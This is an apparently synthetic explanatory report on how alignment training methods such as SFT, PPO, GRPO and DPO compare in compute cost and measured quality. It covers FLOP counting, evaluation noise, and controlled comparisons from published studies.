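# Comparing alignment training methods on cost and measured quality

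## The training methods and what a comparison between them measures

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Developers therefore train it further, and alignment training is the part of this further training that aims to make the model behave as they intend. They can choose among several methods, which differ in the data they need and the computation they do at each step, so one may cost many times as much as another.

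Alignment training methods often differ much less in their evaluation scores than in their costs. Suppose a developer trains the same pretrained model by two methods. One resulting model scores 76 on an evaluation and the other scores 75, but the first cost six times as much to train. The extra point might be a real advantage of the expensive method, and worth the money. It might also be due to chance, and repeating the comparison would reverse it. Telling the difference requires knowing roughly what the methods do and how the evaluation scores are produced.

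### Supervised fine-tuning

In this report, x is a prompt, y is a response, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces y when given x. Researchers call π_θ the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The model writes one token at a time, so π_θ(y | x) is the product of each token's probability given x and the tokens before it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs prompts paired with example responses written by people or another model. Each training step computes the loss −log π_θ(y | x) for each pair in a batch and adjusts the weights to make the example responses more probable. The model generates nothing during training. SFT treats every example as a response to imitate, so its data can't indicate that one response is worse than another. The methods below allow for this, and they usually start from a model already trained with SFT.

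Any of these methods can train all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product BA the model adds to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Normally, A starts with random values and B with zeros, so training begins with the unmodified model.

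### Reward models and the objective

Preference data consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Call the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l. A reward model r_φ, with weights φ of its own, turns such labels into a score for any single response. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

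$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. Each training step lowers the negative log of this probability, which raises the score of the response the labeller chose relative to the other's.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the standard objective:

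$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over prompts x from a set 𝒟 and responses y that the model in training generates. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. 𝔻_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the trained model produces responses that are improbable under the reference model.

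The coefficient β sets the price of that departure. Without any price, the model could drift to responses unlike those on which the reward model learned, where a high score means little. One can see the effect of β in the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by one unit, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. So β changes the target of the training as well as its pace, and two teams that both report "PPO" but use different β have trained towards different models.

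### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute that solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, describes the loop for proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current model generates responses, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the reference model computes the probabilities of the same tokens so that the program can subtract the KL penalty. A value model predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward received minus the reward the value model predicted, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

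PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. It tracks the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the rollout was made. Once an update pushes this ratio outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a small preset number, the token stops contributing to updates. After one to four updates, the program generates fresh rollouts from the changed model. PPO uses four networks and trains two of them, the policy and the value model. It needs preference pairs for the reward model and prompts, which don't need written responses.

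Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps most of PPO but removes the value model. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses earns 1 and the others 0, the successful one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whereas PPO computes a separate one for each token. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

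GRPO is common in training for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. Lambert notes that many of these set-ups also drop the KL penalty and the reference model it requires. Readers therefore cannot tell from the algorithm's name alone which networks a run used or which objective it optimized.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and avoids both the reward model and the rollouts. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

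$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the language model and its reference, so one can fit the language model to the preference labels directly. The loss is

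$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where 𝒫 is the fixed set of preference pairs and the other symbols are as before.

Each training step takes a batch of pairs, computes the probability of each response under the model and under the frozen reference, and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order count for more. The model and the reference start out identical, so all pairs count equally at first. β plays the same role as before. For a preference to count as 88% certain in the loss, the bracket after σ must equal 2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 2 at β = 1 but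 by 20 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore allows, and in effect requires, a much larger movement away from the reference.

DPO and PPO share an objective and are equivalent at the ideal solution, but actual training can end elsewhere. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one loses probability faster. Lambert describes this risk in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject.

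*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model assigns the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the only preference label ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, even if the model writes the third 90% of the time. The RLHF objective rules that model out, because its optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a reward factor, which leaves the third at zero. Real language models almost never give a response a probability of exactly zero, and the example doesn't show how often training would produce such a model. It does show that DPO's fixed pairs can leave other responses unconstrained, whereas PPO still gets a signal on them because it scores new responses that it generates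 during training.

### What goes into a score

Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at particular moments, and an evaluation scores one of them. If the questions have checkable answers, the score is usually the percentage correct. For open-ended responses, developers often use a judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human. The results are usually summarized as a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's response to another's. For instance, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to judge summaries of Reddit posts side by side on 500 samples.

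For a model trained by method A, one can write the observed score as

$$S_A = \mu_A + t_A + e_A$$

The first term, μ_A, is the average score that method A would reach on this metric over many training runs with the same settings. The second, t_A, is the chance difference between this run's model and that average. The third, e_A, is evaluation noise.

The result of a training run depends partly on random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. In the LoRA runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the seed sets the starting values of the matrix A and the order of the training examples. PPO and GRPO also sample rollouts, and an early difference there can grow because the changed model writes the next batch. The result also depends on when training stops. Besides seed noise and data-order noise, *Signal and Noise* (2025) lists checkpoint-to-checkpoint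 noise, which is the movement of the score among the last checkpoints of a single run. Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise takes little compute to measure, but those checkpoints share one set of starting weights and one data order, so their spread may be a poor guide to where another run would have ended.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides evaluation noise into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the two together give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 76 and 75. A judge's random mistakes add to this error. Wang also counts training seeds as a source of prediction noise, but it is better to treat them separately when comparing methods, because more questions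 and more sampled answers reduce e_A but not t_A.

### Why one run per method is not enough

Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$S_A - S_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (t_A - t_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Even if the developer evaluates thoroughly enough to make the last bracket vanish, a one-point lead for the expensive method could have several explanations. The methods may truly differ by one point. The cheap method may be two points better on average but have had a run three points unluckier than its rival's. Or the expensive method may be four points better, with luck hiding three of them. A single run of each method gives only the sum of the two remaining brackets, and further testing of the same two models can't separate them. Luck can hide a difference as easily as it can create one, so a near-tie that seems to favour the cheaper method may conceal a real advantage for the expensive one.

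Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that concluding recipe B is worse than recipe A from a single run of each assumes that recipe A would get the same score if it were run again. Using the same seed for both methods doesn't solve this, because an order of examples that happens to suit DPO may not suit PPO, so the effects of chance don't cancel out.

A significance test on the evaluation questions cannot establish that one training method is better than another, though papers often use it this way. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) distinguish a model, meaning one particular set of weights, from the learning approach that produced it. The test assesses whether one model would beat another on further questions of the same kind. Its result can be correct even if the winning model's learning approach is no better.

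Whether this matters depends on the decision. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) distinguishes evaluating a system, which developers will deploy exactly as it is, from evaluating a method, which they expect to run again on other data. A developer about to release the checkpoint that scored 76 keeps the benefit of its lucky training run, so only evaluation noise is a concern. If the developer is instead choosing a procedure for the next five models, the relevant figure is μ_A, because the first run's luck won't carry over to them.

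Even μ_A depends on the settings used with a method, such as the learning rate and β. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore recommend trials that vary the data sample and the settings as well as the initial weights. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) goes further and argues that runs which differ only in their seed give a small and biased sample of what a method can produce. A comparison of DPO and PPO thus partly measures how well someone tuned each of them, and the tuning budget, meaning the number of settings tried or the compute allowed for finding a good configuration, is part of the comparison.

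All of this concerns quality as the metric defines it, and the metric may be the wrong one. Ferrer and colleagues hold that a metric should express the value a user will get from the system, and that developers often fall back on default metrics that do not. Suppose a judge favours long answers and one method produces longer answers. The bias is then part of μ_A, so it will recur with every new seed, and adding questions will only make the estimate of the biased value more precise.

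## What each method costs to train

Most of the computing cost of training comes from arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). Before training starts, one can estimate the amount of arithmetic from N, the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D, the number of tokens it processes.

### Counting operations

For each token, a model multiplies nearly every weight by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a forward pass over D tokens takes about 2ND operations for a model with N weights. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and takes about 4ND operations, for a total of about 6ND. LoRA skips most of the gradients for the frozen weights, which lowers the total to about 4ND. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2ND.

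SFT thus takes 6ND FLOPs. Reinforcement learning takes 8ND, with 2ND to generate the rollouts and 6ND to train on them. DPO also takes 8ND, but the extra 2ND is for the reference model's forward pass over the same responses. *When and What to Teach* (2026), a study of training web agents, uses a factor of 8 for DPO and 6 for both SFT and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

PPO's additional networks add more. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, list the passes that each network makes. If all the networks are the same size and the program trains on each rollout once, the costs add up as follows, in multiples of ND:

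| Method | Generation | Reference model | Reward model | Value model | Policy update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | – | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| DPO | – | 2 | – | – | 6 | 8 |
| GRPO, answers checked by a program, no KL penalty | 2 | – | – | – | 6 | 8 |
| GRPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 12 |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The value model requires a lot of compute because it runs a forward pass to score the rollouts and then trains on them. Each further training pass over the same rollouts would add another 12ND to PPO's compute.

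The number of tokens usually matters more than these factors. For one prompt and responses of 500 tokens, SFT on a single example takes 3,000N operations, DPO on a pair takes 8,000N, and GRPO with eight rollouts takes at least 32,000N, more than ten times as much as SFT. Generation can also involve far more tokens than training does. With equal numbers of tokens, it would account for a quarter of the 8ND. In the agent training that *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes, it accounted for 89% of the operations, counting both the text the model read during its rollouts and the text it wrote.

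Papers also differ in what they count. For GRPO, *BREAD* (2025) uses a factor of 6, for one forward and one backward pass per rollout. *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses 8, which includes the reference model but no separate generation pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts both and gets 10. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) gets about 12, because its program also recomputes the probabilities of the rollout's tokens under the policy that generated them. *Planner-R1* (2025) takes its figures from its training software's log, which covers parameter updates but not generation. Some of these differences come from the training itself, and others only from how the compute was counted. If DPO's factor is 8, then depending on the paper, GRPO takes less compute per token than DPO, the same amount, or up to about 50% more.

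### GPU-hours, memory and time

GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run, are closer to what a developer pays for than an operation count, which doesn't show how long the GPUs will be busy. For methods that do similar work, the two measures agree quite well. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four A100 GPUs in 4 hours 20 minutes with DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes with SimPO. DPO took 1.36 times as long, close to the 1.33 predicted from the factors 8 and 6.

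Generation can take much longer than a reference model's forward pass, even when both use the same 2ND of compute. A model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, so a 4,000-token response takes 4,000 forward passes in sequence. During training, the text already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens at once. Besta and colleagues add that good software can hide some of the delay by scoring finished responses while the model is still writing others.

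Measured comparisons of PPO with methods that use less compute vary a lot. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for methods that train on fixed data, a ratio of 11. The paper acknowledges that its PPO system was not fully optimized and left GPUs underused because some computations had to wait for others. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports 67 GPU-hours for PPO and 48 for DPO to reach the same 65% win rate, a ratio of 1.4. Its carbon figures imply about twice as many hours for both methods, so the ratio is more usable than the totals. The first paper also trained until convergence, while the second trained until the model reached a target score.

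Model size also affects how many GPU-hours a given number of operations takes. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (2023), SFT of a 33-billion-parameter model on mathematics took 4.6 times as many operations as SFT of a 7-billion-parameter model, but 6.1 times as many GPU-hours. The 33-billion-parameter run used a different scheme for distributing the model across GPUs, and moving data between GPUs takes time without adding operations.

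A method that needs a manageable amount of computation can still need too much memory. Training a network takes memory for its gradients and optimizer state as well as its weights. *VinePPO* (2024) puts PPO's value network at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. DPO's reference model is easier to remove from memory. *Tulu 3* (2024) computed the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and stored them, so the model took up no memory during training. For a single pass through the data, this saves memory but very little computation.

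Even on a single measure such as time, the ranking of methods depends on whether one compares individual steps or the total needed to reach a given score. VinePPO replaces the value model with additional generated text, which made each step up to five times slower than PPO's on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. It still reached PPO's peak accuracy in a third of the time because it needed a ninth as many steps. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar reversal between prompts and operations. Training with 64 rollouts per prompt improved accuracy faster per prompt, but training with 5 improved it faster per operation, at least early on. A developer with few prompts and idle GPUs might reasonably choose 64.

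### Checking published multipliers

People often summarize these costs as a single multiplier. Raheja and Pochhi put SFT at 1×, DPO at 1.5× and PPO at 4–8×, and advise readers to choose PPO only if they can afford it. They give no hardware, token counts, measurement or derivation for these numbers. The PPO row describes Llama-3-8B, but it cites the 2022 paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. That paper predates Llama 3, so it can't have measured the model's training cost. A multiplier of 4–8 isn't implausible, since measured ratios fall both above and below that range, but it is better to treat it as a guess.

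*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for SFT and 60 for PPO, about 12 times as much. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The PPO figure includes some continued pretraining, which the team mixed in to protect the model's other abilities. Both figures are small compared with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3, and Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that they omit the cost of collecting human labels. The ratio comes from one model, one pair of datasets and 2022 software, so it is weak evidence of how much compute PPO needs today.

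### A worked example

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) publish enough detail in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* to check a cost comparison from start to finish. They compared the usual sequence, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation of expert solutions and reinforcement learning in one stage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that averaged 4,200 tokens.

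SFT went through the data three times, at 6ND:

$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times (3 \times 46{,}000 \times 4{,}200) \approx 2.43\times10^{19}$$

The reinforcement learning stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, and a program checked the answers, so the factor is 8. The short version of this stage had 50 steps, each with 128 problems and eight rollouts per problem, again averaging 4,200 tokens:

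$$8 \times (7\times10^9) \times (50 \times 128 \times 8 \times 4{,}200) \approx 1.20\times10^{19}$$

The short sequence took 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. ReLIFT, which alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on problems that the model fails to solve, took 8.76 × 10¹⁹, or 2.4 times as many, the most of any method compared with the short sequence. Its 500 reinforcement learning steps, with rollouts of about 3,000 tokens, used 8.60 × 10¹⁹ operations, and its SFT updates used the rest. LUFFY, which puts one expert solution among every seven rollouts, took 6.65 × 10¹⁹. These counts cover response tokens only.

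The cheaper sequence also scored higher, averaging 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.2 for SFT alone, 48.8 for ReLIFT and 46.3 for LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues averaged three training runs for their own method, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but ran each rival method only once. LUFFY's developers had reported 50.1, so the reproduced score of 46.3 may understate its performance. The cheaper sequence still beat the best published mixed-policy result, SRFT's 53.2, but on three benchmarks outside mathematics it averaged 59.2, below SRFT's published score of 62.5.

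The paper's headline score of 57.0 comes from a run with 500 steps of reinforcement learning, not 50. Limozin and colleagues do not list that run's compute, but their formula gives about 1.45 × 10²⁰ operations, more than either ReLIFT or LUFFY. The claim to score higher with less compute therefore holds only for the 50-step run. Most of that run's saving comes from taking a tenth as many steps. Nobody tested ReLIFT or LUFFY with 50 steps, though their slowly rising training rewards suggest that they would have done worse.

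Earlier papers reported that mixed-policy methods beat SFT, but Limozin and colleagues traced much of that result to two software bugs. To save memory, training programs often split a batch into small pieces and sum their gradients before changing the weights. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the first piece's gradients when the optimizer's data was stored in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU. The other bug averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gave too much weight to tokens in pieces with fewer tokens. Correcting both bugs raised the SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0 on a slightly different set of benchmarks, and correcting the DeepSpeed bug alone raised it to 53.4. An independent implementation scored 53.8.

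The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the competitor's scores, because the mixed-policy methods ran on software without it. SRFT's developers also trained their baseline with a larger batch and a learning rate ten times lower than the other teams used. SFT scored 48.3 with their settings and 53.8 with the others. None of these faults would show up in a cost estimate. A baseline run with the bugs processes the same number of tokens as a correct one, yet here it lost more points than 50 steps of reinforcement learning gained.

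### Costs outside the final run

Operation counts normally cover one successful training run. A developer also pays for training data and labels, any reward model, tuning, failed runs, evaluation and engineers' work.

Limozin and colleagues used no compute to generate the 46,000 solutions in the worked example, because DeepSeek-R1 had already written them. That model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so at 2ND it needed roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to write them once, more than the 50 steps of reinforcement learning used. The true figure is higher because the dataset's builders discarded wrong and overlong solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) includes such waste by counting 2RND operations for a problem that needs R attempts to yield one correct solution. Leaving out the compute used to write the solutions doesn't affect the comparison with ReLIFT and LUFFY, which use the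 same solutions, but it would favour SFT in a comparison with a method that needs none.

Labelling preferences with an AI model also takes compute. *Introspective X Training* (2026) counts this as 2 × (the annotating model's parameters) × (the tokens it reads and writes) and adds it to the training compute. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model reads each preference pair once and writes only a short verdict, and a 7-billion-parameter model then trains on the pairs with DPO. Labelling takes about 140 billion operations per token and training takes 56 billion, so labelling uses two and a half times as much compute as training. Human labels are measured in money or hours instead. DPO and PPO can often use the same preference labels, in which case labelling doesn't affect the comparison between them, but PPO still needs extra compute to train the reward model. The written answers for SFT may cost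 more or less than preference labels.

Tuning can multiply the cost of a run several times. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with many combinations of learning rate and β. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which implies that the best would win 84.5% of pairwise comparisons with the worst. The worst combination made the model worse than the SFT checkpoint it started from. Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets, and the loss on held-out preference data was a poor guide to them. Developers therefore can't just copy settings from a paper, and they need to evaluate each candidate model's responses.

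Trying the nine combinations that Mahadik and colleagues used at every model size takes nine training runs. They found that partial runs gave useful rankings after 20–30% of training. A developer who stopped eight of the nine runs a quarter of the way through would use as much compute as three full runs, at some risk of stopping the best one. Scoring the candidates also takes compute, and they used eleven benchmarks, four of which needed a judge. The whole study used about 11,849 H100 GPU-hours for training and evaluation. Few developers would use that much, because the study's purpose was to map the settings. The total covers only completed jobs, not any runs that crashed or were abandoned.

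Engineering time is the hardest item to estimate. The DeepSpeed bug entered the library in September 2024 and affected several research teams' baselines. Limozin and colleagues confirmed the problem by comparing results between independent implementations, which takes people's time as well as additional runs. PPO needs software that coordinates four networks and moves rollouts between them, while DPO's computing workload is much like SFT's. PPO therefore probably takes more engineering time to set up and debug, but none of these papers measures how much more. A laboratory that already has a working PPO system also needs less of that time than a team building its first.

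### Cost per point gained

Cost per point gained combines cost and quality in one number. For a method A that costs more than a method B, it is

$$\frac{C_A - C_B}{S_A - S_B}$$

where C is a method's cost and S its score. In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, 50 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT cost 1.20 × 10¹⁹ operations and gained 3.4 points, or 3.5 × 10¹⁸ per point. Choosing the 500-step run instead of the 50-step one costs a further 1.08 × 10²⁰ and gains 1.4 points, or 7.7 × 10¹⁹ per point. The later points were about 22 times as expensive as the earlier ones, which is useful to know when deciding how long to train.

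Cost per point becomes unreliable when the gain is small, because chance then accounts for much of the measured gain. If the true gain from the longer run were 0.9 points instead of 1.4, each point would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and if it were 1.9, each would take less than half that. The measure is even less reliable with a single run of each method. In the earlier example, the developer's expensive method cost six times as much as the cheap one and scored 76 against 75. If the cheap method costs one unit, the observed extra cost is five units per point. With a true advantage of four points, it would be 1.25 units. If the cheap method is really two points better, the formula gives −2.5, which is meaningless as a cost per point.

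The choice of what to count can matter as much as chance. If the operations used to generate rollouts are left out, which lowers the factor from 8 to 6, each of the 3.4 points gained from reinforcement learning would take 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the developer had run nine full trials to find the settings, and all of them were counted, each point would take 3.2 × 10¹⁹, twelve times as many for the same model with the same score. The choice of benchmark also matters. Outside mathematics, the same 50 steps raised the average by 6.8 points, which halves the operations per point. Most of that increase came from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which the SFT model had scored no better than guessing.

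## Controlled comparisons of the methods

Estimating cost per point requires a difference between two scores, which can be attributed to the training methods only if the runs differed in nothing else. The runs should share a starting model, data, code, tuning budget and evaluation. The DeepSpeed bug, for example, lowered an SFT baseline by about five points even though the method, data and settings stayed the same.

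Controlled comparisons can match training data only in part because the methods need different kinds of data, so "the same data" usually means the same labels. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained DPO directly on a set of preference pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and took the prompts from the same set. PPO also learned from responses it generated itself, which DPO never saw, but this is part of the method.

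Papers that propose a new method seldom meet these conditions. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) complain in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* that researchers usually test new methods against few and inconsistent baselines. Li (2026) adds in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that each paper uses its own base models, datasets and benchmarks. One reason is the compute required, since every baseline needs its own search for good settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight methods took about 651 GPU-days. Incentives probably matter too, because a team knows its own method well and has more reason to keep tuning it than to tune the baseline. Copying the baseline's score from an earlier paper takes even less compute, but then the code and settings differ as well.

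### DPO and PPO in 2024

In early 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that DPO held many of the best results on academic benchmarks, yet commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming to find out whether DPO was really better or whether PPO could do much better on those benchmarks.

The dialogue experiments trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant responses. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response on 42% of prompts and the DPO model's on 30%, and judged the rest ties. The experiments also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses, labels them with a reward model, trains on them and repeats. GPT-4 preferred PPO to this version by 36% to 28%.

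On the safety dataset, DPO's score depended heavily on the starting model and the training pairs. When training started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of DPO's responses were safe. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Also removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning, and its responses were also more helpful.

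The programming results differed most. The table gives the percentage of introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, that each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Starting model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Code Llama 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| Code Llama 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

PPO's lead at 34B came from several changes to its training setup. The first version, with a batch size of 64, solved only 18.0% of these problems, fewer than either SFT or iterative DPO. Stopping there would have suggested that DPO was the better method for code. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised PPO's result to 38.1%, and a larger batch raised it to 42.3%. Slowly updating the reference model toward the policy brought it to 44.4%.

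DPO may not have run at its best. On CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, the DPO model solved nothing and wrote many meaningless snippets, while SFT reached 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The zero score looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of DPO. Mahadik and colleagues later found that bad settings can leave a DPO model worse than the checkpoint it started from.

Ivison and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison a few months later. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released model that had gone through SFT, and used five preference datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples and averaged the scores over eleven benchmarks in six categories. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average.

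If the methods were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, PPO would win all five about one time in 32. That is fair evidence of a difference, but all the runs shared a starting model and one team's approach to tuning, so a weakness in DPO's settings could have affected all five. PPO's advantage also varied by category and dataset. PPO did better on coding by 2.9 points but worse on truthfulness by 2.5. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from one dataset, collected from Chatbot Arena users, on which DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

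The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues used DPO on 14 preference datasets and obtained average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer building a general assistant might reasonably spend money on better preference data before using several times as much compute for a 0.7-point gain. The case for PPO is much stronger in competition programming, where it improved on SFT at 34B and neither version of DPO did.

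### Equal sweeps across seventeen algorithms

Spangher and colleagues tried to remove the tuning advantage by giving every algorithm a search of the same size over training settings. They trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, to summarize Reddit posts and to act as a helpful and harmless assistant. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. They varied the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty for every algorithm, and chose the third setting to suit each one after talking to the methods' developers. The study took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

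A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each algorithm's responses with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates, where 50% would mean no improvement over SFT. REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO, makes responses more probable in proportion to their reward. Its baseline version first subtracts an expected reward from the actual reward. Best-of-N cloning generates several responses and trains the model to imitate the best one. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses.

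| Algorithm | Summaries (%) | Assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning are consistently the best, but the table supports this for only some of them. IPO did well on summaries but was hardly better than SFT as an assistant. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on summaries could easily be noise. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. PPO trailed DPO by ten or eleven points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, but the paper mentions no repeated runs with different seeds.

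Giving each method the same number of tuning trials can still favour some methods. Most of the best learning rates were the lowest that Spangher and colleagues tried, so some algorithms might have improved at still lower ones. The third setting in PPO's sweep was the temperature, which controls how random its rollouts are. Xu and colleagues got their large gains from batch size and from rescaling the advantages. PPO's sweep included neither, so it may have missed settings that would have helped PPO more.

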